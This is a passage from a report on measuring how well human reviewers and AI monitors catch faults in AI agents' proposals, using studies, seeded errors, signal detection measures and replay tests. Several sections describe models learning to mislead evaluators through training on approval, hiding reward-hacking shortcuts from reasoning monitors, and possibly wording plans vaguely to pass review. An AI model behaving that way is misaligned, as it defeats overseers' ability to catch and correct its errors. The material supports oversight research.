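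After the first three tasks, the researchers showed people how their solutions had done. The share of silent faults that people fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. People did extra checks about as often as before, but they aimed them better and interpreted the results better. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument about feedback, though practice may also have helped, and one participant said the feedback had suggested "a trap in the questions". Average confidence hardly changed.

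A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, reviewers may easily miss a reliable agent's mistakes, which usually come after a long run of good work.

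### Faults in the structure and faults in the facts

Whether people find a fault also depends on where the fault is visible. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed office tasks correctly. In some sessions, people saw a chat window with a list of completed steps and the final output. In others, they could also open a diagram that software had drawn from the log of the agent's actions. The diagram had a box for each step and lines for the data passing between steps. Clicking a box showed the step's input and output.

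People judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone (30 per cent) and in 15 of 23 with the diagram (65 per cent). The benefit varied with the fault:

| Fault | Correct with chat alone | Correct with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant news articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out one of three lists of books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
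| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The diagram helped most with the articles and the books, where the fault changed the structure of the work, so that two lines led to the wrong boxes or a branch was missing. The unused reviews also left a gap in the diagram, but it was subtle and most people overlooked it. With the fictional place, all the steps were present and correctly connected, but one of them relied on a false belief about one line of a CV.

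The payroll server error is like the fictional place error in that a diagram would not reveal it. A diagram of the shutdown would have boxes for reading the logs, selecting idle servers and stopping them, all in the right order. If the plan had skipped the backup before deleting old files, a diagram could make the missing step easy to see.

People also miss errors when the AI guesses at missing information. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm asked a web-browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of the three then got the right answer. Another participant, ordering a pizza, read in a log that the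 agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

A second source would have exposed the pizza error at once, and comparing sources also worked in the study with the diagrams. People who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the original request, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the final output did so in 1 of 10. People chose how to review, so some of the difference may be because more careful people chose to compare sources.

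Every run that people reviewed in that study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the diagram also led people to reject good work.

### A faster display and more confident mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to design a better display for the browsing agent. Their second study compared three summaries of what the agent had done: a flowchart of its actions, a short text whose claims linked to screenshots, and what they called a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet, whether the agent had met them, and what it had assumed.

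For the cloud bill, a requirement might be "no server on the list is in use", and an assumption might be "three weeks of logs are enough to show whether a server is in use". A reader who sees the assumption written down has a fair chance of thinking of jobs that run once a month, which three weeks of logs could miss.

Twelve people identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. The specification also took them longest. Each display came with different questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the gap may be due to easier questions.

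The flowchart did poorly while the diagrams in the office tasks did well, but the faults were different. The diagrams helped mainly when a step was missing or led to the wrong place. The browsing agent's errors were often in what it had read or failed to read on a page, and a flowchart leaves out those details, so the sequence of steps can still look sensible.

The third study tested an improved specification, linked to the full log, against the ordinary display. Another 12 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They were right 77 per cent of the time with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers out of 48. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary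 one.

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so their *catch rate*, the share of bad proposals that a reviewer stops, was 54 per cent both times. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. The sample is too small to rule out a real improvement, but it offers no sign that the new display helped people stop errors.

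The extra confidence may have come from the ticks. The display marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent's log recorded it as complete, even if the log was wrong. If the agent had wrongly concluded that no server on the list was in use, a green tick beside that requirement would repeat the mistake but look like an independent check. Listing the agent's assumptions doesn't have this problem, because it presents them as unconfirmed. Participants liked the list, and some had used it to find errors in the second study.

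### Making people stop and think

Designers can also keep the display the same and require the reviewer to answer a question before continuing. They call such a question a *cognitive forcing function*. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two questions on people reviewing AI plans. Their 214 participants did five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: one had a wrong step, one was missing a step and one had irrelevant steps. One group of participants had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step. A second group had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

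The people who identified assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest faulty plans. They did significantly better than the people who considered a failed step, but not significantly better than those who just clicked "Proceed". So there is some evidence that asking people to identify assumptions works better than asking them to consider a failed step, but much less evidence that either question works better than asking nothing.

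A second analysis in the same paper makes even this uncertain. After adjusting for the task and for people's traits, it estimates accuracy at 33 per cent for those who identified assumptions and 52 per cent for those who had no question. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, but the second reverses the order of all four groups and the difference between tasks with and without errors. A coding mistake is a likely explanation, because swapping the codes for right and wrong answers in one analysis would produce exactly this pattern. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is a weak reason to add the question to a product.

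Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either alone, although doing both did not significantly improve their judgements. A company that chose the design its engineers rated more useful could easily choose the wrong one. People can also dislike designs that help them. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing people to think reduced overreliance on single recommendations, but people found the most effective designs frustrating.

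In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions did at least change what people read. Some had gone straight to the draft, and the questions led them to go back to the plan and the source documents. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that one step relied on information nobody had given the AI. The same kind of gap hides the payroll server, and a reviewer can find such a gap without knowing anything about payroll.

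### What reviewers know that the AI doesn't

The meta-analysis covers only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, so these results don't show that a company should always remove the reviewer once an AI is better at the task. Reviewing the forty servers may require both. The AI can read a year of logs in seconds, while the engineer may remember that a colleague moved the payroll in March and never updated the wiki.

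Many tasks also have no right answer until the user supplies part of it. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest price or the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A more capable model could find the price of a child's ticket, but it would still need the user to say where the family lived. For this reason, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to remain important even as models improve.

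Reviewers may also be worth having even when they lower average accuracy. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes, of which 98 are good, one wastes a little money and one stops the payroll. A reviewer who blocks the payroll change but also refuses three good ones reduces the number of correct decisions from 98 to 96. Most companies would still prefer to have the reviewer. The experiments in the meta-analysis used measures such as accuracy and error, and a measure that counts every mistake equally would show this reviewer making the results worse.

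All of this favours asking people about things they know. In the wildfire game, software similarly ruled out the worst moves and players chose among the rest. For the cloud bill, the AI could sort the servers by activity and ask the payroll department, "Does anything of yours run on these machines at the end of the month?" Someone there could answer in a minute, whereas an engineer shown "Approve shutdown of 40 servers?" has to repeat the whole analysis or take it on trust.

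People may still need to review an AI's plan even if it asks for everything relevant at the start. Participants in the aquarium study wanted the agent to ask more questions, preferably all at once, but several also changed their requests after seeing what it had found, and some preferences occurred to them only then. The engineer might answer every question about the company's servers and not think of the payroll until she sees server 17 on the list.

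## How to measure reviewability

Reviewability depends on the reviewer, the time allowed and the kind of fault, so a figure for it means little unless the company states all three. An engineer with ten minutes might well notice that a plan skips the backup but miss that the usage logs begin the day after payday.

A company can measure reviewability with seeded errors, known faults that a tester puts into proposals. The tester takes fifty sound plans, adds to each a server that somebody needs, and mixes them with unaltered plans. Engineers review them all during ordinary work, while the tester keeps the seeded plans from reaching the real servers. The test measures the catch rate and the *wrong-refusal rate*, the share of good proposals that a reviewer stops.

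### Catching more and discriminating less

A reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything, so the two numbers have to be read together. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens, combines them. It assumes that each proposal arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and that she refuses when her suspicion passes a threshold. Bad proposals arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d prime"):

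*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrong-refusal rate)

The function *z* turns a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. A reviewer who refuses at random has a *d*′ of 0.

Suppose Ana and Ben review the same proposals. The last two columns show what each reviewer would catch with a different threshold, if the assumptions hold.

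| | Catch rate | Wrong-refusal rate | *d*′ | Catches when refusing 10% of good proposals | Catches when refusing 50% of good proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 60% | 94% |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | 50% | 90% |

Ben catches more bad proposals, but he is slightly worse at telling bad from good. If Ana became as suspicious as Ben, she would catch more than he does. A company can change a reviewer's threshold with an instruction, but raising *d*′ takes better information, more time or more skill.

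A catch rate alone doesn't determine *d*′. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Their *d*′ was 0 if they also refused 13.6 per cent of safe commands, and 1.2 if they refused 1 per cent. In Yan's smaller study, the people who had to review every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went too far and 5.9 per cent of those the task required, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.8.

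### Faults that pass the tests

Seeded errors are useful only if they resemble the faults reviewers will meet. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built three sets of 100 software tasks to test AI models that monitor other AI agents. Their methods for creating faults would work just as well for testing people.

The SilentSwap set contains programs with five changed behaviours each. One change made a scoring program accept answers that were similar in meaning, where the documentation required an exact match. Each change had to leave the program passing all its existing tests but make it fail a new test written for that behaviour. Each change was also checked alongside the other four, in case one fault hid another. A second set, SpecGAP, had requirements deleted from the task's documentation, and the monitor had to identify which of the program's behaviours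 the document no longer covered.

The third set, FeedbackTrace, uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. Sun and colleagues cut off each record just before the objection and asked the monitor to find the decision that prompted it. A company could run a similar test by showing reviewers its proposals from last year that someone later reversed, in their original form.

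Sun and colleagues measured false alarms by giving three models, in each set, 50 cases that warranted telling the user and 50 that didn't. Each model worked from either the raw record or a graph that software had built from it. The graph groups the record into what the user asked for, what the agent did and what came back, and links each item to its source. The table gives the results for FeedbackTrace, with *d*′ calculated from the published percentages.

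| Monitor | Input | Catch rate | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw record | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised record | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Raw record | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Organised record | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw record | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised record | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

Luna has by far the highest catch rate and the lowest *d*′, because it flagged nearly every case. With only 50 cases of each kind, any single *d*′ here could be off by half a point or more. There is stronger evidence that organising the record helps, since *d*′ rose in eight of the nine comparisons across the three sets.

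Better access to the evidence would fix only a minority of the mistakes. When Sun and colleagues traced the failures in their main test, the model already had the relevant evidence in 69 to 81 per cent of those in SilentSwap and SpecGAP, and in all of those in FeedbackTrace. A reviewer could likewise have the payroll server's month-end spike on the screen and not work out what it means. People may fail differently, though, since a tired engineer might never scroll down to the spike.

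A deployer also needs enough seeded faults. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent. An engineer who gets thirty proposals a day, one in a hundred of them seeded, would take about eight months to see fifty. The company can pool several engineers' results. It could also seed more often, but reviewers would start to expect faults, and the measured catch rate would be higher than the rate at which they normally catch real ones.

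### What thirty seconds of review is worth

A review takes time, and *d*′ doesn't show whether the time is well spent. A simple estimate is

value of a review = chance of harm × catch rate × loss − cost of the review.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 proposals would do $10,000 of damage, and an engineer who costs $120 an hour spends 30 seconds reviewing each one. Each review then costs $1, and reviewing breaks even if the engineer catches 10 per cent of the harmful proposals. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, a review prevents $1.36 of damage on average, so it is just worth doing. At about 5 per cent, the rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts, it prevents $0.50 and the company loses money.

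It makes sense to allocate review time according to how much damage each proposal could do. A ten-minute review costs $20, and the average proposal carries only $10 of expected damage, so spending ten minutes on every proposal would lose money even if the reviewer caught every error. But if shutting down forty servers has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected damage is $500, and a ten-minute review would cover its cost at a catch rate of 4 per cent.

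The catch rate in the formula should count only harm that nothing else would have stopped. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers added only 6 catches in 1,053 to those of the automated check. Where such a check is already in place, the same 30 seconds of review would be worth about 6 cents, or more if the danger depends on something only the company knows.

Wrong refusals also cost money. If each good proposal saves $50, Ana's reviews prevent $6 of damage per proposal and lose $5 in savings, a net gain of $1 before the cost of her time. Ben's reviews prevent $9 of damage but lose $25 in savings, a net loss of $16. If the possible loss is $1 million instead of $10,000, Ben's reviews prevent $900 of damage per proposal while Ana's prevent $600, and the $25 hardly matters. Ben is then the better reviewer despite his lower *d*′, but Ana would outperform him if someone told her to refuse more.

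The chance of harm is the hardest number to estimate. A company that has seen no serious harm in 1,000 proposals can't rule out a true rate of 3 in 1,000, which would triple the value of every catch. The formula also assumes that stopping a bad proposal prevents the loss, but the AI might reach the same bad result by another route, or might have corrected the mistake itself later.

### Replaying the run without the intervention

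A tester can find out whether an intervention changed the result by running the same job with and without it. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* with AI reviewers and a simulated online shop. AI agents, which they call workers, handled jobs such as refunding late deliveries and cancelling recalled orders. A program then compared the final refunds, cancellations, stock levels and emails with the correct ones. Because the simulation is deterministic, the researchers could restore it exactly to its state before any step.

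A reviewing model read the record of a failed job and chose one step to replace with a different action. The researchers restored the shop to that point, carried out the new action and let the same worker finish the job, five times over. Then they did it all again with the worker's original action in place. The score, which they call *causal repair*, is

share of successes with the new action − share of successes with the original action.

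The second term is a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. When the researchers picked steps at random and changed nothing, the worker still succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time because it got another try. Without this control, the reviewer would get credit for successes that came only from the extra try.

Thirteen models reviewed 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a causal repair of 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On one job, the worker had sent a faulty email about late-delivery compensation. Seven models replaced the email, which raised the success rate from one in five to five in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund instead, and the success rate fell from three in five to zero. Someone who only counted interventions would still have recorded the refund change as a catch.

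Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once per job and wasn't told how the job would end. They mixed the 62 failures with 25 jobs that were going to succeed.

| Supervisor | Failing jobs in which it intervened | Average effect on failing jobs, live | The same, when told afterwards that the job had failed | False alarms |
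|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | +47.1 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | not tested | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | +32.3 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | +37.1 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | +45.2 | 3 of 25 |

Counting every intervention in a job that was going to fail as a catch would give all five supervisors catch rates of at least 95 per cent, but their interventions rescued fewer than half of those jobs. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards and the weakest at preventing them. It tended to step in early and make the worker read another document, after which the worker could still make the same mistake. This was the only significant gap between explaining failures and preventing them, so it may be peculiar to that model. It is still a reason to test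 reviewers under the conditions in which they will work, including not knowing whether anything is wrong.

The evidence comes from one simulated shop, and one worker model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The reviewers were AI models too. A company could apply the same method to human reviewers if it keeps a test copy of its servers. When the engineer removes server 17 from the shutdown list, the company can run the month-end jobs on the copy twice, once with her list and once with the AI's. The placebo matters less for a fixed list than for an agent that makes new choices on every run.

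### Taking the plan away

Comparing a run with and without a plan can make the plan look less important than it is. Suppose the engineer approves a plan to check the oldest servers first, and the AI would have started with those anyway. Deleting the plan changes nothing, but if she had changed "oldest" to "newest", the AI might have started with the newest ones.

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, measured both effects. They chose tasks, such as handling customers' orders, in which an AI could usefully look up either of two things first, A or B. They gave it a plan that put A first, a nearly identical plan that put B first, or no plan. In the retail tasks, a model called GPT-5.6 Luna began with A 90.9 per cent of the time under the A plan, 84.9 per cent with no plan, and 0.3 per cent under the B plan. The figures fit together as follows:

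effect of switching the plan (90.6 points) = effect of removing it (6.0) + gap between no plan and the B plan (84.6).

A tester who only removed the A plan would conclude that the model largely ignores plans, when in fact it follows them almost perfectly.

Without a plan, the model's choice can also depend on trivial things. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the records in a list, the share of runs without a plan that began with A fell by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task. Switching the plan still moved the choice by at least 96.7 points in either order. So a replay without the reviewer's plan might give the opposite answer just because someone had sorted the server list differently.

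Li and colleagues found that following a plan didn't make the models noticeably more successful. Across 1,080 complete tasks, the success rate with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one, and none of the differences in the retail and airline tasks was statistically clear. The study tested how plans steer AI agents, so it doesn't show how well people review plans. Its results suggest that a company should replay at least three versions of a job (with the approved plan, a changed plan and no plan) and compare how each one ends, as well as what the AI does first.

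### What a check costs

All these measures require knowing which proposals were good. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes determine this in minutes. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write proofs in enough detail for a small program to verify every step. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and included a version in Lean. Mathematicians therefore don't have to trust the AI's reasoning or look for gaps in it. They still have to read the theorem and its definitions, because a proof can pass the check and be a correct proof of the wrong statement.

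Parts of the cloud bill can work this way. A script could reject any plan that includes a server that has exchanged data with the payroll provider in the past thirteen months. The engineer would then review one rule instead of forty serial numbers, and the script would apply that rule the same way to every server. The rule could still be wrong. If it said "three weeks" instead of "thirteen months", the payroll server might pass.

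A biologist can't reliably tell from a protein's sequence whether it will bind to its target, so reviewability at a desk is poor and designs need laboratory tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported tests of proteins that its GPT-6 models had helped to design, and about 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets. The poor reviewability matters less because a failed design costs only the price of a test. The test shows whether a protein binds, but finding out whether it would be safe in a patient takes years and far more money.

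There may be no way to test how well people review strategy advice. If an AI recommends moving a company to another cloud provider, the company will see what happens if it moves or if it stays, but not both. A bad year might follow good advice. Testers can insert wrong prices or faulty arithmetic into the recommendation and count how many errors the managers catch, but this only measures how well managers check figures. Nobody can calculate a catch rate for bad advice without an agreed way to label advice good or bad.

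### Training for the reviewer

Developers can also train an AI to produce answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model to recognise correct solutions, and a larger one to write solutions that the small model would accept. In some rounds they rewarded the larger model for correct solutions, and in others for wrong ones that the small model accepted. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging solutions from the first kind of round and worse at judging those from the second. A model trained only to be correct solved more of the problems than the one trained to write solutions that were easier to check.

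Ordinary training on people's approval can make a model's answers less reviewable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that evaluators judged correct. The models became more convincing but not more accurate. After the training, people who had a few minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The reviewers and their time limits were the same, so the increase came from the change in the answers.

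The same thing can happen to a measure that reviewers rely on. Many developers look for the shortcuts of reward hacking by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open talk of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related words in the reasoning, fell by 61 per cent. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

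Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

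Training strengthens any behavior that lowers the penalty. If a model is penalized for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them, and not writing about them may be easier to learn. Mentions of shortcuts were informative only while nothing in training depended on them. If a developer rewards the cloud-bill AI when reviewers refuse few of its plans, it may learn to propose better plans or to describe them vaguely, as in "consolidate storage". If the developer rewards it for faults that reviewers catch, it may learn to make its faults obvious in cases that look like tests.

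Measures can also fail when people have a stake in the results. Engineers whose bonus depends on finding seeded errors will learn what the tester's errors look like, and they may search for those instead of thinking about the payroll. A company should therefore change its seeded errors regularly and keep some of them, and some reviewers, out of anything it uses to train the AI or set pay. Choosing the version of the AI that scores best on the reserved errors is also a form of training on them, though a weaker one.

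### Figures to publish

This report proposes that anyone who deploys an AI with a human reviewer publish at least six things for each kind of proposal. The examples are invented.

| What to publish | Example for the cloud bill |
|---|---|
| Who reviewed, for how long, and the kind of fault | Twelve engineers, a median of 40 seconds, servers that look idle but are needed |
| Seeded errors caught | 30 of 50 |
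| Good proposals refused | 20 of 200 |
| Harmful proposals found in real use, before or after approval, and the typical loss | 2 in 1,600, about $8,000 each |
| Results on replay, with and without the reviewer's changes | Payroll ran in 19 of 20 replays with the changes and 4 of 20 without |
| Whether training or staff pay depended on any of these figures | No |

From these figures, a reader can calculate that the engineers have a *d*′ of about 1.5 and that each review prevents roughly $6 of damage for $1.33 of an engineer's time, before the cost of wrong refusals. Counts are better than percentages here because they show how much evidence there is. The table omits the approval rate and the reviewers' confidence because neither shows whether reviewers catch faults. A deployer that can't fill in a row should still publish it, marked "not known", as would be the case for most rows if the AI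 gives strategy advice.

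## Why competition moves AI from proposing to acting

Reviewing an AI's proposals takes engineers' time, and a company that skips the review can offer the same service sooner or for less money. Critics of tool AI have long expected this to push people towards agents, including people who would rather keep a person in charge. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest case, arguing that agents get more done and that the power to act makes a system more intelligent. If the second claim is right, a company that keeps its AI from acting will get worse advice as well as slower results.

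### What people pay for

People mostly want results, and advice is a substitute for them. A driver wants to arrive. An investor has little use for even an excellent share tip that is good for only a few microseconds. A company wants a smaller cloud bill and would rather not read plans for reducing it.

In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team, and the person's part has shrunk over time. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the program suggested several moves and the person, often a much weaker player, picked one. Teams won games with this proposal-only arrangement for a while, but from around 2007, according to Gwern, they increasingly lost because the person made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

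Chess teams could learn quickly whether the person was helping, because every game has a clear result and a loss has no consequences beyond the game. A company that stopped reviewing server shutdowns might save money for months before it found out what the reviews had been preventing.

### The speed limit of review

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole job becomes when one part of it speeds up. The parts that don't speed up limit the gain. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of the whole decision. No trading firm could compete at that speed, so firms keep people out of individual decisions. People may then struggle to work out what has gone wrong before losses mount,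 as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

The same calculation works for office tasks. Let *h* be the time a person needs to do a task alone, *a* the time the AI needs, and *r* the time a person needs to review the AI's version. Then

speed-up = *h* / (*a* + *r*).

As *a* falls towards zero, the speed-up approaches *h*/*r* but never passes it. If the task takes an engineer 60 minutes and the review takes 6, the company can do it at most ten times as fast. A rival that skips the review has a speed-up of *h*/*a*, which has no such limit.

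| Time the AI needs | Speed-up with review | Speed-up without review | The rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.7 | 2 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 6 minutes | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 8.6 | 60 | 7 times |
| 6 seconds | 9.8 | 600 | 61 times |

When the AI needs half an hour, not waiting for the engineer would make the company only 1.2 times as fast, and few companies would risk the payroll for that. When the AI needs six seconds, waiting for her gives up nearly all of the possible speed. The engineer is as quick and careful as before, but the company loses more speed by waiting for her each time the AI improves.

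The company can only partly get around this limit. The AI could start other tasks while she reads, but she would still finish only ten reviews an hour. Hiring more reviewers would raise total output but not output per person. She could review only one task in ten, which would raise the limit to a hundredfold, but then nobody would read the other nine.

The rival's speed also depends on how often its AI makes mistakes, because mistakes take time to repair. If 2 per cent of the unreviewed tasks fail and each failure takes five hours to repair, repairs average six minutes per task, so the rival can't gain more than tenfold either. If the engineer would have caught all of these failures and could have corrected them in no extra time, the two companies have the same limit. Competition therefore favours dropping review when failures are rare, quick to repair, or hard for reviewers to spot. A company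 also has a reason to drop it when somebody else bears the consequences of the failures.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's second argument begins with a short proof. An agent can do anything a tool can by sending messages and taking no other action, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever action helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to hold back and enough time to benefit from exploring. The proof compares the best possible systems, though, and a real agent that mistakenly identifies the payroll server as idle does more damage than a tool that makes the same mistake.

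The more practical claim is that a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program crashes if its server has less than some unknown amount of memory, between 0 and 1,024 gigabytes. An AI that picks its own tests can try 512 first, then 256 or 768, and keep halving the range. It finds the threshold to within a gigabyte in ten tests. An AI that is given tests at random sizes would need about 2,000, on average, to narrow the range that far.

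Some skills may be nearly impossible for a system to learn without choosing which actions to try. Random movements of a robot arm almost never grip anything, so a record of them contains hardly any successes. The system controlling the arm has to try its best guess, see what happens and try a better one. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but it needed to play against itself to become better than any person.

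However, much of what Gwern counts as action happens entirely inside a computer. His examples include networks that choose which part of an input to concentrate on, or how long to calculate before answering. AlphaGo played against itself on a simulated board. A proposal-only system can do all of these things. The cloud-bill AI, for example, can decide which logs to read first.

The argument is stronger when the test changes something real, such as the memory of a working server. Even then, the AI can propose each test and let an engineer run it. Ten approvals of six minutes each would add an hour, which is tolerable. At that rate, a robot arm that needs 10,000 attempts would require 1,000 hours of approvals, so in practice someone has to let it move by itself, perhaps inside a cage.

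The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that intelligence has to come with agency. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he points out that an ordinary person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no aims. Similarly, a person could use the intelligence of a model trained to predict text, and so could an agent built on top of the model. Barak estimates that 99.9 per cent of the computing power behind a system like GPT-3.5 went into training it to predict, and that a little further training made it a useful chatbot. He argues that a model can make trillions of small corrections only by learning from stored data, because acting and waiting for a reward takes too long.

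Barak doesn't expect this to keep people in charge. He accepts that companies will build agents and that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits. One commenter added that competition gives people a reason to turn predictors into agents.

His estimate is also out of date. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift from training on prediction towards reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from training after the prediction stage. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. For one coding model, Cursor's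 Composer 1.5, the later training used more computing power than the prediction stage. That claim comes from *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a summary of Cursor's disclosures by the marketing firm Digital Applied, so it deserves some caution.

The layer of training that Barak called light has clearly become heavier, which supports Gwern's view of how developers get the most capable models. But a company decides separately whether to let such a model act on its systems. It can take a model that learned by acting in a huge number of simulated tasks, give it read-only access to the billing records, and ask it for three plans. The company then keeps most of the model's intelligence but gives up the speed of letting it act. It still doesn't get the kind of tool Karnofsky described, because a model rewarded for results may also have learned to word its plans to influence the people who read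 them.

### A tool economy and an agent economy

Letting AI act could bring very large gains to a whole economy. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) modelled two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace them and multiply. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, with different guesses for the unknown quantities.

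| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. The average is higher because growth was extremely fast in a few runs. At the median rates in the table, Agent World would be about 1.65 times the size of Tool World by 2045, but the ratio of their average sizes is more than 3.5.

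The model makes a large gap almost inevitable. In Agent World, each AI agent does the work of between one and ten people, and companies create more agents by buying more computers. In Tool World, the number of workers can grow only as fast as the human population. Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising" for this reason. Tool World did slightly better in about 2 per cent of the runs, when the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. Sytsma also assumes that safety and control are solved problems, so Agent World has no accidents, and no mass unemployment or political backlash slows it down.

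Tool World makes pessimistic assumptions about what tools can do. In it, AI raises output only by helping researchers find new ideas, and it makes each researcher at most 1.9 times as productive. If an engineer approved an AI's plan and finished an hour's work in six minutes, the time saved would not directly raise output. The model describes narrow assistants, so it is poor evidence about a generally capable AI whose plans people review. The result also depends heavily on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, a number that Sytsma varied a thousandfold and classed as highly speculative.

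In this model, a gradual move towards agents would capture little of the gain. Growth took off mainly in runs where agents made up more than 90 per cent of the research workforce. When they made up less than a quarter, the economy grew only a little faster than Tool World. If that is right, a country that adopts agents cautiously may see small benefits for years and conclude it should have gone further.

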